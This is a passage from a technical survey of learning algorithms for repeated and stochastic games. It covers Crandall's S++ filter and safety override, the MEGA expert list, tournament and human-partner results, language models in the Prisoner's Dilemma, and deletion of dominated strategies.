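If D(T)/T falls to zero or below in the long run, the learner's average is at least as high as φ's would have been. A maximin expert therefore gives the learner its security level. An expert such as Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm, which learns a best response to partners with limited memory, gives the learner targeted optimality.

Proving compatibility requires a further step, which Crandall's proof leaves out. In self-play, the learner's partner is a copy of the whole expert algorithm, so the formula only guarantees what Godfather would earn from that copy, however well Godfather may do against another Godfather. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it would earn enough, because the copy has no disappointment either. The copy must therefore average at least 0.6 against a leader that enforces mutual cooperation, which it can do only by cooperating in nearly every round.

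No algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid disappointment against every partner, as the partner with a secret sequence shows. Crandall therefore settled for low disappointment in experiments, within 1,000 rounds against a range of published algorithms.

### Cutting the list

Crandall first gave full lists of experts to four existing selection methods: Exp3, EEE, the S-algorithm and UCB1, which also has a regret bound. None quickly reached low disappointment against all the learning partners. They spent many rounds on bad experts, and their constant switching made it hard for a partner to learn how to respond.

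The remedy is a filter that can be added to any such method. It works as follows:

1. Estimate each expert's potential, the highest average payoff the learner can reasonably expect from it.
2. Set the aspiration level α to the highest potential of any expert.
3. Keep only the experts whose potential is at least α. If there are none, use the best-response expert.
4. Let the selection method choose one of these and follow it for τ rounds.
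5. Update the aspiration using the average payoff r from those rounds, then return to step 3 with fresh estimates of potential:

α ← λ^τ · α + (1 − λ^τ) · r, with λ = 0.99.

A leader's potential is what the learner would earn if the partner responded as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the four leaders have potentials of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The maximin expert's potential is the security level, also 0.2. The best-response expert's potential is what it expects to earn based on its record of the partner. The potential of a follower with a target is the target's payoff if the partner's recent actions fit a leader with the same target, and zero otherwise.

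Suppose α is 0.6 and the partner shows no sign of leading. The only leader still available is the one for mutual cooperation. If the learner averages 0.2 per round, α falls to 0.5 after 29 rounds, which makes the leader for taking turns available, and to 0.4 after 69 rounds. The learner thus tries its most ambitious plans first and sticks with them long enough for a partner to notice.

Crandall marks the filtered versions with two plus signs, so S++ is the S-algorithm with the filter. It follows an expert until some joint action occurs for the second time, then compares its average payoff r over that stretch with its aspiration α. If r is at least α, it keeps the expert. Otherwise, it keeps the expert with probability (r/α)ⁿ, where n is the number of different joint actions in the stretch, and if it doesn't, it picks one at random from those that remain after filtering.

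Removing experts could mean removing the best one. Proposition 5.1 rules this out under two conditions. One is that no expert's potential is lower than the highest average it could ever earn. The other is that the filter compares potentials with the lowest aspiration so far, instead of the current one. Then at least one of the following holds:

- the learner's long-run average is at least the potential of the best expert for that game and partner; or
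- from some round onwards, the best expert is always in the reduced set.

To see why, suppose the learner's average stays below the best expert's potential. The aspiration is a fading average of the learner's payoffs, so at some point it must drop below that potential too. The lowest aspiration so far can never rise, so the expert stays in the set. The selection method may still not choose it, however, and the proposition gives no payoff guarantee in that case.

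Crandall's implementation meets neither condition. It uses the current aspiration, which can rise and exclude an expert again, though Crandall reports similar results with the lowest aspiration. Some potentials are also too low. For example, constant defection has a potential of 0.2 as the maximin expert but earns 1 per round against a partner who always cooperates.

### Keeping the security level

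In the Security Game, the row player's maximin expert always plays a and has a potential of 0.84. The leader that aims for (b, d) has a potential of 1.00. The aspiration therefore starts at or near 1.00, and the filter removes the maximin expert before the first round.

This does limited damage by itself. In each round the aspiration moves a hundredth of the way towards the learner's payoff. As long as the aspiration is above the security level, every unit the learner loses relative to that level lowers the aspiration by at least 0.01. The aspiration starts at 1.00, so it must fall to 0.84 before the learner has lost much more than 16 units in total. If the column player always plays c, the leader averages 0.56, and the maximin expert becomes available again after about 45 rounds.

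The greater danger is that the selection method may afterwards pass over the maximin expert while the aspiration keeps falling. The S-algorithm accepts any expert that meets its aspiration, even one that earns less than the security level. Exp3 would be secure if a maximin expert were always on its list, but the filter can remove that expert, so Exp3 isn't guaranteed to be secure either.

Crandall therefore adds a safety override, borrowed from M-Qubed along with its proof of long-run security. Once the learner's total loss relative to its security level exceeds a limit C, the reduced set becomes the maximin expert alone. (A separate override selects the best-response expert if it is in the reduced set and has the best record.)

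Crandall sets C to 100. A row player that got 0 in every round of the Security Game would lose 0.84 a round, so it would wait about 119 rounds for the override. If it kept following the leader for (b, d) against a partner who always plays c, it would lose 0.28 a round and wait about 357. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the security level is only 0.2, so the override can't take effect in the first 500 rounds. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it can't take effect in the first 100 rounds of any game. The guarantee holds in the long run but gives no protection in the short interactions Crandall designed the method for.

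### Tests against other algorithms

Crandall tested the filter in ten games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Security Game. The twelve partners were four fixed strategies, four reinforcement learners and the four unfiltered expert algorithms. By round 1,000, all four filtered algorithms had an average disappointment below 0.05 and did substantially better than the originals. They were still ahead after 50,000 rounds. Most of the gain came from the filter, since the two overrides usually made little difference.

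One exception was the first 100 rounds against Bully, when EEE did better without the filter. The experts that did best against Bully often had low potentials. Because the filtered version started with a high aspiration, it could not use them until that aspiration fell.

Crandall also ran tournaments on 50 random three-action games. Godfather and a version of Manipulator based on it earned the most in the first 100 rounds, but S++ was close behind, with no statistically significant difference from Godfather. By 1,000 rounds S++ had overtaken all six of the established algorithms in the tournament, and by the end it matched M-Qubed. When Crandall added random errors to the players' knowledge of each other's payoffs, Godfather, Bully and both versions of Manipulator earned much less, while S++'s earnings hardly fell. Crandall's explanation is that those four each rely on a single computed equilibrium,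 whereas S++ keeps comparing many, so if errors spoil one target, another may still work.

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms on two-action games covering 144 payoff structures. They produced 18 rankings, one for each of six measures in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. S++ came first or joint first in 15 and second in the other three. The table also gives the rankings for one of the measures, an algorithm's worst relative score, which shows how well it limits its losses.

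| Algorithm | Mean rank | Worst-case rank, 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S++ | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Manipulator | 3.7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Bully | 4.8 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| S++ with simpler experts | 6.1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| M-Qubed | 13.2 | 15 | 19 | 5 |
| Godfather | 15.3 | 11 | 16 | 23 |
| Exp3 | 17.2 | 16 | 23 | 6 |

Bully tied with S++ for the highest average payoff in the longest games, but did very badly with some partners. M-Qubed and Exp3, which both have long-run security guarantees, limited their losses well only in the longest games. S++ depends heavily on its list of experts. With the same filter but simpler experts (fourth row), it fell from first to tenth on the worst-case measure in the longest games.

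These are rankings, so they don't show how large the margins were, and they could change with a different field of competitors.

### Playing with people

S++ was less successful with human partners. In four games of at least 50 rounds, S++ and a person reached the Nash bargaining solution, which Crandall and colleagues count as mutual cooperation, in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. According to the 2017 preprint of the paper, S++ cooperated with people as often as people cooperated with each other.

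Crandall and colleagues then let the players send each other messages from a fixed list before each round. The messages were not binding and did not directly affect payoffs. Their new algorithm, S#, extends S++ by announcing its current expert's plan, including any threat of punishment, and by using its partner's proposals to narrow the set of experts it considers. If the partner proposes that both cooperate, S# considers only experts that are consistent with the proposal and can still meet its aspiration. If there are none, it ignores the proposal.

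A partner could exploit this by proposing cooperation and then defecting. S# therefore gives a partner's proposals less weight the more often the partner breaks them.

In the final study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a turn-taking game without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more often still, and even without messages they cooperated about as often as human pairs with messages. Many participants stopped cooperating after establishing cooperation, which nearly always lowered their own payoffs, and many broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S#.

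### Later learners

Newer algorithms from Crandall's group have outperformed S++ in short games. In *AlegAATr the Bandit*, Pedersen and Crandall (2023) examine the assumptions behind each expert. For instance, a leader that punishes is based on the assumption that punishment will bring its partner back to cooperation. Small programs check how well such assumptions fit the partner's behaviour, and a model trained before the game uses the results to predict each expert's payoff.

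In three 20-round games, AlegAATr earned significantly more than S++ on average. It also did better in five 50-round games, both against copies of itself and against other learners. Its largest lead, 0.20 on a normalised scale, was against partners that each followed a single expert, and it had trained with such partners. When 33 people played 20-round games against the algorithms, AlegAATr and S++ did not differ significantly. AlegAATr has a maximin expert, but no rule like the safety override forces it to use that expert after heavy losses.

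Pedersen and Crandall (2026), in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, use S++ only as a training partner. They train neural networks to choose among experts, and score the networks separately on competition and cooperation. On the cooperative scale, 0 is the security level and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The competitive scale runs from the lowest possible payoff to the best available against uncooperative partners. The table shows results for a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays −1.

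| Learner | Competitive score | Cooperative score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network with standard training, sees the last round | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Network with two-phase training, sees the last round | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Network with two-phase training, sees AlegAATr's checks | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| AlegAATr | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Two-phase training first chooses experts at random, then chooses those that seem best on the evidence so far. The standard method, which mixes the two kinds of choice, mostly taught the network to defect.

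The learners that cooperated more also protected themselves less. In the competitive test, the partner always defected, so a player could guarantee −1 by defecting but got −3 by cooperating. If −3 is the bottom of the scale, AlegAATr's score of 0.54 means it averaged about −1.9 per round, roughly 0.9 below its security level.

### Language models as players

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested language models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. The models did at least as well as the best of 240 classical strategies, such as tit-for-tat, but were worse than people at adapting when a partner changed strategy mid-game.

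Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that language models did particularly well in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma family but poorly in games that require coordination. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, as especially unforgiving. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner went back to cooperating. Crandall's leader for mutual cooperation would have forgiven that partner after one round.

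In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) repeated the test of messages with a language model in place of S#. They had 234 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the rest with each other. After each round, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing. Without messages, people cooperated with the model in 49 per cent of rounds. A free-form chat before the first round raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. These figures are for rounds in which the person cooperated, while Crandall and colleagues counted rounds in which both players did, so we can't use them to tell whether GPT-5.2 is a better partner than S++ or S#.

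The model nearly always opened by cooperating, and it rarely defected first. When people could chat before every round, unconditional cooperation best described their play with the model, at 40 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when the partner was human. Defection was so rare that Anwar and Georgalos couldn't cleanly separate unconditional cooperators from people who would have retaliated. A player can guarantee 17 points a round in this game by defecting, whereas a true unconditional cooperator would be guaranteed nothing.

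## MEGA: reducing a stochastic game to a handful of strategies

S++ computes its experts from a payoff table, so it only works for games small enough to have one. Crandall's next method builds a similar list of experts for stochastic games, in which each round is a long series of decisions. Crandall (2014) called the method Gabe, for "game abstraction by experts", in *Non-Myopic Learning in Repeated Stochastic Games*, and renamed it MEGA in the 2015 conference version. Crandall claims that a handful of strategies can preserve the full game's security level, some of its best responses and some of its Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. This is largely true of the list itself, but a learner has to choose from the list as it plays, and in some of Crandall's tests the learner earned less than its security level.

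### Two neighbours and one power supply

In Crandall's main example, two players share a small electricity grid. Each has ten tasks a day, and each task has a time window, a load and a value. The grid generates a limited amount of electricity every hour and stores up to five unused units. If the players try to use more than is available, a blackout empties the storage, their current tasks fail, and they share a penalty of 2.

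Player 2's best task is worth 22.2 and must run in hour 4 or 5. There is enough power for it only if player 1 delays a task worth 7.0, which can wait until hour 6 or 7. Player 1's best task is worth 20.2 and must run in the last hour of the day. It can run only if player 2 gives up a task worth 5.7 in the hour before. Each player therefore loses much less by cooperating than the other gains. But player 2 benefits in the morning and doesn't have to return the favour until night, so on any single day it would do better to break the deal.

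The state of this game consists of the hour, the stored electricity and the tasks that a player could still run at that moment. There are 2,033 states. A pure strategy that ignores earlier days fixes one action for each state, so if every state offered two actions, there would be 2²⁰³³ such strategies, or about 10⁶¹². A strategy that reacts to earlier days needs an action for every combination of state and history. With |S| states, |H| histories and two actions each, the number is

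2^(|S|·|H|).

Just remembering whether the partner kept its word yesterday would raise the exponent from 2,033 to 4,066.

### At most 13 experts

MEGA replaces all of these strategies with a list of at most 13 experts. In each round, a selection method such as S++ or Exp3 picks one expert, and the learner follows it until the round ends. Before it starts, the learner needs both players' payoffs and the probabilities of moving between states.

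MEGA first finds target solutions. Like Munoz de Cote and Littman's FolkEgal, it treats the two players as one decision-maker who maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs. FolkEgal adjusts the weight to search for a single point, whereas MEGA solves the problem for a range of weights. In the electricity game, nine weights produce six different solutions.

| Weight on player 1's payoff | Player 1's daily payoff | Player 2's daily payoff |
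| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 or 0.2 | 11.3 | 40.0 |
| 0.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| 0.4 | 38.3 | 31.8 |
| 0.5 | 39.8 | 30.3 |
| 0.6 or 0.7 | 41.2 | 28.6 |
| 0.8 or 0.9 | 42.0 | 26.3 |

In the top row's solution, player 2 keeps its evening task and player 1 loses the task worth 20.2. In all the other solutions, both players run their best tasks.

The players can also alternate between two of these solutions on successive days, which adds 15 candidates. As with S++, Crandall leaves out longer cycles.

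A long list would slow down the selection method, so MEGA keeps at most five targets. One is the solution that gives the worse-off player the highest payoff, measured directly rather than as a gain over the security level. In this game, that solution is (36.8, 32.7). Two more are each player's favourite among the solutions that give the other player at least its security level. The last two are the candidates furthest from those already chosen, to add variety.

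Each target gets a leader, which plays its part and punishes a partner who departs from the target, and a follower, which plays its part unconditionally. That makes up to ten experts. The other three are:

- a maximin strategy;
- a model-based learner, which records how often the partner has chosen each action in each state and computes the best plan against those frequencies;
- Bouncer, which chooses the action that it expects to leave the two players' payoffs closest together, even if both are low.

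Crandall added Bouncer for partners that can't understand a threat. A learner that looks only at the current state can't connect a punishment with its own earlier actions. Bouncer predicts what such a partner will do and tries to make sure in advance that the partner won't come out ahead.

### Why the security level survives

Let Σ be the full set of strategies and Φ the reduced set. U(φ, τ) is the player's long-run average payoff when it uses φ and its partner uses τ. The security level of the reduced set is the best guarantee that any of its members offers:

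v(Φ) = max over φ in Φ of ( min over τ of U(φ, τ) ).

The partner may still use any strategy in the game. Every member of Φ also belongs to Σ, so v(Φ) can't be higher than v(Σ). But Φ contains a maximin strategy, which guarantees v(Σ), so v(Φ) can't be lower either. The two levels are equal, up to any error in computing the maximin strategy.

This argument works for any reduced set that contains a maximin strategy, but it doesn't show that the set keeps good equilibria. In the Security Game, a reduced set can keep a maximin strategy and still lose a good equilibrium. The row player's security level is 0.84, and the outcome that both players prefer to the stage equilibrium is (1.00, 0.67). In that outcome, the leader plays b and punishes each departure with one round of a.

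| What the row player keeps | Payoff it can guarantee | Can it sustain (1.00, 0.67) as an equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always a | 0.84 | No |
| Always b | 0 | No, because the partner gains by playing c |
| The leader | 0.42 | Yes |
| Always a, and the leader | 0.84 | Yes |

Two strategies are enough to preserve both properties here. The row player would need only one if its leader punished forever, because its attack strategy is also its maximin strategy.

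In Chicken, the threat strategy cannot also guarantee the player's security level, because the threat is to dare. In Powers and Shoham's version of the game, a reduced set containing only a leader that punishes forever has a security level of 0 instead of 1. Adding the strategy of always yielding restores the level to 1 without removing the threat.

The proof assumes, however, that the player picks one expert and stays with it. A learner switches, and switching can destroy a guarantee that every expert on the list has. In the Security Game, suppose one expert always plays a, and the other plays b until its partner plays c, then plays a forever. Both guarantee an average of 0.84 in the long run, the second because it has at most one bad round. But if the learner restarts the second expert every two rounds and its partner always plays c, the learner's payoffs alternate between 0 and 0.84, for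 an average of 0.42.

### Best responses, eventually

The claim about best responses relies on the model-based learner and covers partners whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Every round starts in the same state, so the player's actions in one round cannot change how such a partner behaves in later rounds. The best plan for one round is therefore also a best response in the whole repeated game. As the learner observes more of the partner's actions, the action frequencies it records approach the true probabilities, and its plan approaches that best response.

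How soon this happens depends on which states the players visit. A day in the electricity game passes through only 24 of the 2,033 states. If the learner never enters a state, it can't find out that the partner would have been generous there, so the property holds only if the learner sufficiently explores every state that matters.

Tit-for-tat and all leaders fall outside the class because they react to the previous round. MEGA's guarantee is therefore weaker here than that of Manipulator, which aims for a best response to any partner with a short enough memory. The followers partly make up for this. When a leader's target is on MEGA's list, the matching follower does well from the first round without learning. The list may contain no good response to a leader with some other target.

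### Which equilibria survive

A solution that maximises a weighted sum of the players' payoffs, with a positive weight on each player, must be Pareto-optimal. If another outcome were at least as good for both players and better for one, it would have a higher weighted sum. If the solution also gives both players more than their security levels, it is an equilibrium of the repeated game by the folk theorem. It remains an equilibrium when one player shortens its list of strategies, because that can't give either player a new way to deviate. Crandall calls these ε-Pareto-optimal equilibria, where the ε allows for small errors in the computation.

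The argument doesn't extend to every target that alternates between two solutions. If the players of the electricity game alternate between (11.3, 40.0) and (42.0, 26.3), they average (26.65, 33.15). If they instead spent one day in three on (11.3, 40.0) and the other two on (36.8, 32.7), they would average (28.3, 35.1), which is better for both. The alternating solution can still be an equilibrium, but it isn't Pareto-optimal. MEGA wouldn't consider the better pattern because that pattern takes three days to repeat.

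There is also a difference between the punishment in the argument and the one in the program. The argument needs a leader that makes every departure unprofitable. Crandall's leaders begin to punish only if a departure meets two conditions:

1. It has lowered the total payoff that the leader expects from the round.
2. That total is now below α, a running average of the leader's payoffs in earlier rounds. At the start, α is the leader's payoff in the egalitarian solution.

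The punishment then lasts until the partner is worse off by a margin δ than if it had kept to the target. Crandall chose this rule because payoffs in stochastic games often vary by chance, and a leader that reacted to every low payoff could get stuck in needless rounds of punishment.

The first condition lets a partner gain as long as the leader doesn't lose. The second is more lenient, because it lets the partner gain at the leader's expense as long as the leader's payoff stays above α. Suppose player 1 leads towards (42.0, 26.3), and α is at its starting value of 36.8. If player 2 finds a profitable departure that lowers player 1's payoff by five, player 1 still gets 37.0, which is above α, and doesn't react. Player 2 can do the same every day. A partner that knew the rule would have a reason to depart from the target, so the pair would not be in equilibrium. The leniency is probably sensible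 in a noisy game, but the folk theorem doesn't cover it.

A repeated game usually has infinitely many equilibria, and MEGA keeps at most five of the corresponding targets so that it doesn't have too many experts to try. As a result, two players with different rules for picking targets could both be looking for a fair, efficient deal but have no target in common.

### Ten algorithms in three games

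Crandall combined the list with two selection methods to make MEGA-S++ and MEGA-Exp3, and compared them with eight other algorithms. Four of these were the maximin strategy, the model-based learner, Bouncer and FolkEgal, each used alone. Bully worked like FolkEgal but enforced the target most favourable to itself. Coop maximised its partner's payoff. CFR ("counterfactual regret"), which came from poker research, played against itself before the game to find an approximate equilibrium of a single round, then updated its strategy as it observed its partner. CFR-NE was the same without the updates.

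Besides the electricity game, the three test games included a Prisoner's Dilemma in a maze with 26,896 states. Two players start in opposite corners. Each earns 30 points for reaching the other's starting point and loses one point per move. Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, explain how the gates in the maze create the dilemma. Gate A is on the shortest route but lets only one player through. If only one player tries to take it, that player gets 22 and the other gets 0. If both try, it closes and they get 7 each after a detour. If both choose Gate B, they get 16 each.

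The third was the Block Game. It has nine blocks of different values, one for each combination of three shapes and three colours. The players take turns to pick a block until each has three. A player scores the total value of its blocks if they all share a shape, all share a colour, or all differ in both. Otherwise it loses a quarter of that total. The three squares are worth 40 in total and the three triangles 10, so players who alternate between the two sets from round to round average 25 each. In the equilibria of a single round, each player collects three blocks that differ in both shape and colour, and scores 18.

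A player can be sure of those 18 points only if the partner is collecting a set of its own, though Oudah and colleagues write that the player can ensure them. For any two blocks, exactly one other block completes a scoring set. A hostile partner always has a turn between the player's second and third picks, so it can take that block if it doesn't already have it. The player is then left with a losing set. The three lowest-valued blocks are worth 0, 1 and 2, so the security level is at most −0.75, far below 18.

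Crandall ran 25 trials of 365 rounds for every pairing. The table gives each algorithm's average payoff over all ten partners, including itself, followed by its payoff in self-play.

| Algorithm | Electricity game | Maze Prisoner's Dilemma | Block Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEGA-S++ | 23.81; self-play 33.01 | 11.60; self-play 15.69 | 22.77; self-play 23.10 |
| CFR | 20.38; self-play 17.55 | 10.04; self-play 7.00 | 20.81; self-play 18.00 |
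| Model-based learner | 20.11; self-play 16.95 | 8.43; self-play 6.11 | 19.27; self-play 15.72 |
| MEGA-Exp3 | 18.31; self-play 23.75 | 9.51; self-play 11.43 | 16.66; self-play 18.88 |
| FolkEgal | 18.00; self-play 34.75 | 10.12; self-play 16.00 | 15.35; self-play 24.96 |
| Maximin | 17.76; self-play 16.76 | 10.04; self-play 7.00 | 5.97; self-play 11.95 |
| Bully | 13.88; self-play 2.75 | 9.70; self-play 7.02 | 17.29; self-play −5.38 |
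| Bouncer | 9.28; self-play 1.20 | 11.04; self-play 7.00 | 12.13; self-play 17.71 |

MEGA-S++ had the highest average in every game.

In self-play, two copies of FolkEgal both aim for the egalitarian solution from the start and get almost exactly its payoffs. MEGA-S++ has to find a deal as it plays, and it still earned between 92 and 98 per cent as much. FolkEgal's overall average is much lower because it keeps aiming for the same deal even when its partner doesn't cooperate. CFR and the model-based learner exploit naive partners and are hard to exploit, but they plan only within a round, so they can't represent a deal that depends on earlier rounds.

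Bouncer did very badly in the electricity game, where two copies averaged 1.20 each. It finished second in the maze, where the best equal outcome is also the cooperative one. It earned 13.87 against the model-based learner, while FolkEgal, whose threats that learner can't recognize, earned 5.74. An expert that does very badly on its own can therefore be worth including, as long as the selection method doesn't select it where it would do badly.

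### Below the security level

The maze also tests whether MEGA-S++ is secure in practice. A player that always heads for Gate A gets 7 if its partner does the same and 22 otherwise, so the security level is 7. The maximin strategy never averaged less than this, but MEGA-S++ fell below that level, averaging 5.86 against CFR, CFR-NE and the maximin strategy, and 5.93 against Bully. In the electricity game, MEGA-S++ averaged 14.00 against CFR-NE, while the maximin strategy earned 16.31 against the same partner.

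Repeated attempts at Gate B may explain the shortfall. Oudah and colleagues found that after MEGA-S++ had settled into mutual defection with a person, it still tried Gate B every few rounds to look for a higher payoff. Each attempt loses 7 points if the partner keeps heading for Gate A, so an attempt in about one round out of six would account for the whole shortfall.

The original S++ has a safety override that switches permanently to maximin after a fixed total loss. Crandall doesn't mention it when describing MEGA, and the scores show that MEGA-S++ either dropped it or never used it in these maze matches. Over 365 rounds, an average of 5.86 adds up to a loss of about 416 points relative to the security level. Crandall had set the limit at 100 for games with payoffs between 0 and 1. If MEGA-S++ had applied that limit to the maze's points without rescaling, the loss would have stopped growing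 soon after it reached 100. If it had rescaled the limit to payoffs between 0 and 22, the limit would have been 2,200 points, well above the actual loss.

Restoring it would be straightforward. Every round begins in the same state, and the maximin expert's expected payoff in each round is at least the security level, so the proof for ordinary repeated games carries over. MEGA-S++ would then be secure in the long run. This would do little for a learner that plays once a day for a year unless the limit were much lower, but a limit that low would cut short the search for cooperation.

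### The same list under Exp3

MEGA-Exp3 chose from the same experts as MEGA-S++ and earned 18 to 27 per cent less, depending on the game. Against the three defectors in the maze it averaged 4.61, further below the security level. In theory, MEGA-Exp3 should be the safer of the two, because Exp3 never removes the maximin expert from its list, so its regret bound implies that its average payoff eventually reaches the security level.

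The word "eventually" is important here. For 13 experts, 365 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard form of the bound allows a total regret of about 290, or 0.79 per round, so a learner could get almost nothing all year without violating it.

Exp3 also explores in a way that suits this list badly. In his tests of S++, Crandall had Exp3 choose an expert at random with probability

√( K ln K / ((e − 1) T) ),

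where K is the number of experts and T the expected number of rounds. With 13 experts and 365 rounds, that is 0.23. If MEGA-Exp3 used the same setting, some unrelated expert would have interrupted whatever it was doing about once every five rounds, for as long as the game lasted. Few partners could make sense of a leader's threat if the leader kept giving way to Bouncer, or to a follower that lets itself be bullied.

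S++ stays with an expert that meets its aspiration, and it starts with only the most promising ones. The payoffs against FolkEgal in the electricity game fit this explanation. Either learner only had to find the follower or the leader for the egalitarian solution and keep to it, but MEGA-S++ averaged 34.15 and MEGA-Exp3 averaged 25.75. Reducing the strategy set made the game small enough to learn, but the selection method mattered about as much as the choice between MEGA and a simpler learner.

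### What would spread in a population

If designers copied whichever algorithm earned the most, MEGA-S++ would spread first in all three games because it has the highest average payoff in the initial mix. What happens next depends on how well other algorithms do against MEGA-S++ rather than against all the algorithms.

In the electricity game, FolkEgal earns 33.83 against MEGA-S++, slightly more than the 33.01 that MEGA-S++ earns against itself. FolkEgal earns 34.75 against itself, and none of the other nine algorithms does better against it. A population could therefore drift from MEGA-S++ to FolkEgal after the uncooperative algorithms have died out. In the maze, FolkEgal and Bouncer also earn slightly more against MEGA-S++ than it earns against itself. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

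In the Block Game, however, Bully has a much bigger advantage. It earns 29.99 against MEGA-S++, while MEGA-S++ earns 23.10 against itself. Bully can't take over completely, because two copies of it average −5.38, while MEGA-S++ earns 7.84 against Bully. By Crandall's averages, in a population of only these two strategies, they would do equally well when about a third of the players used Bully. Everyone would then average about 17.9, slightly less than the 18 points in a single-round equilibrium. Because MEGA-S++ adapts sensibly to a bully, an opponent benefits from bullying it, which is the problem that led DiGiovanni and Tewari to design LAFF.

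### With people, and with words

Oudah and colleagues tested MEGA-S++ with human partners in the maze and the Block Game, for just over 50 rounds each. Twelve people played with MEGA-S++, twelve with CFR, and 24 with each other, without knowing who or what their partner was. By the end of the maze game, five of the twelve pairs with MEGA-S++ had settled on mutual cooperation, compared with three of the twelve human pairs and none of the pairs with CFR. In the Block Game, few pairs of any kind learned to take turns getting the squares.

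Another advantage of a short list of experts is that each expert follows a plan simple enough to put into words. In a second study, a small robot spoke for MEGA-S++. When it only commented on what had already happened, cooperation in the maze hardly rose. When it also announced its plans, including its threats and when it would forgive, the number of people who cooperated by the end rose to between nine and ten out of twelve. In the Block Game, nine of the twelve took turns getting the squares, compared with seven of twelve human pairs who were free to talk. These groups are small, and the people in the second study knew they were playing with a robot.

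S#, the later algorithm that also uses its partner's messages, has a similar list of strategies. According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020), its list for a 15-round version of the Block Game included a maximin strategy, a best response to the partner's past behaviour, and leader strategies for several Pareto-optimal deals. The deals ranged from S# always getting the squares, through taking turns, to letting the partner have them. Crandall and colleagues leave for future work games with more than two players and games with information that one player can't see.

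## Three other ways to shrink the strategy set: dominance, abstraction and strategy populations

MEGA builds its short list of strategies around security and good equilibria. Three more general methods shrink the strategy set without targeting either. A player can delete actions that never seem worth playing, merge situations that look alike, or start with a few strategies and add others as needed. Each method keeps the security level under certain conditions, but all three can lose the Pareto-optimal equilibria that make repeated play worthwhile.

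### Deleting dominated actions

One action strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the partner does. It weakly dominates the other if it never earns less and sometimes earns more.

A player can delete its own dominated actions without lowering its security level. If action t dominates action s, the player can take a maximin strategy and move all the probability on s to t. The payoff against each partner action stays the same or rises, so the new strategy still guarantees v₁, and it never uses s. Nath, in *Game Theory and Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, proves the same result for players who use only pure strategies.

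Deleting the partner's dominated actions is riskier, as a game from Nath's lectures illustrates.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The column player can guarantee itself 1 by playing Left. If it crossed out Bottom, which Middle weakly dominates, its security level would appear to be 2. But against Left, the row player gets 2 from either Middle or Bottom, so it could play Bottom without lowering its own payoff and leave the column player with 1.

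Strict dominance doesn't remove the problem. In the game that Powers and Shoham use to show the value of teaching, Down always gives the row player a payoff one higher than Up does.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The column player's security level is 2/3. Deleting Up would make it appear to be 1, because Left guarantees 1 against the row player's remaining actions but earns nothing against Up. A hostile row player might play Up even though doing so lowers its own payoff by 1. Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *Strategic-form games*, base the repeated deletion of dominated strategies on the hypothesis that everyone knows rational players avoid them. A security level has to hold against irrational partners too, so a player should compute it without deleting any of the partner's actions.

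Deleting strictly dominated actions doesn't change the equilibria of the stage game. A strictly dominated action is never a best response, so every equilibrium gives it zero probability. Deleting it can't create a new equilibrium either, because a player who would gain by switching to the deleted action would gain even more by switching to the one that dominates it.

Deleting weakly dominated strategies can remove the better of two equilibria. In Nath's game, (Middle, Left) and (Middle, Right) are both equilibria, with payoffs (2, 2) and (3, 2). Deleting Top, Right, Bottom and Centre in that order leaves only (Middle, Left). Deleting Bottom, Left, Centre and Top in that order leaves only (Middle, Right), which is Pareto-optimal. In both orders, each strategy is weakly dominated when it is deleted.

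In a repeated game, even a rule that deletes only strictly dominated actions can remove the best equilibria. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so the rule deletes "cooperate". Each player's security level is still 1 and the stage equilibrium survives, but the players can no longer reach (3, 3). In the Security Game, c strictly dominates d, so the rule deletes d and the players can no longer reach (b, d). In Chicken, neither action dominates the other, so the rule deletes nothing.

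Dominance in a single round doesn't imply dominance in the repeated game. Constant defection doesn't dominate constant cooperation in the repeated game, because against tit-for-tat it earns only 1 while constant cooperation earns 3.

Comparing whole strategies would avoid this mistake, but it wouldn't shrink the set. If two deterministic strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can lead to different play, some partner steers the game to the point where their moves first differ, then cooperates forever if the player makes the first strategy's move and defects forever if it makes the second's. The first strategy averages at least 3 against this partner, and the second at most 1. Another partner does the reverse, so neither strategy dominates the other.

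### Merging similar situations

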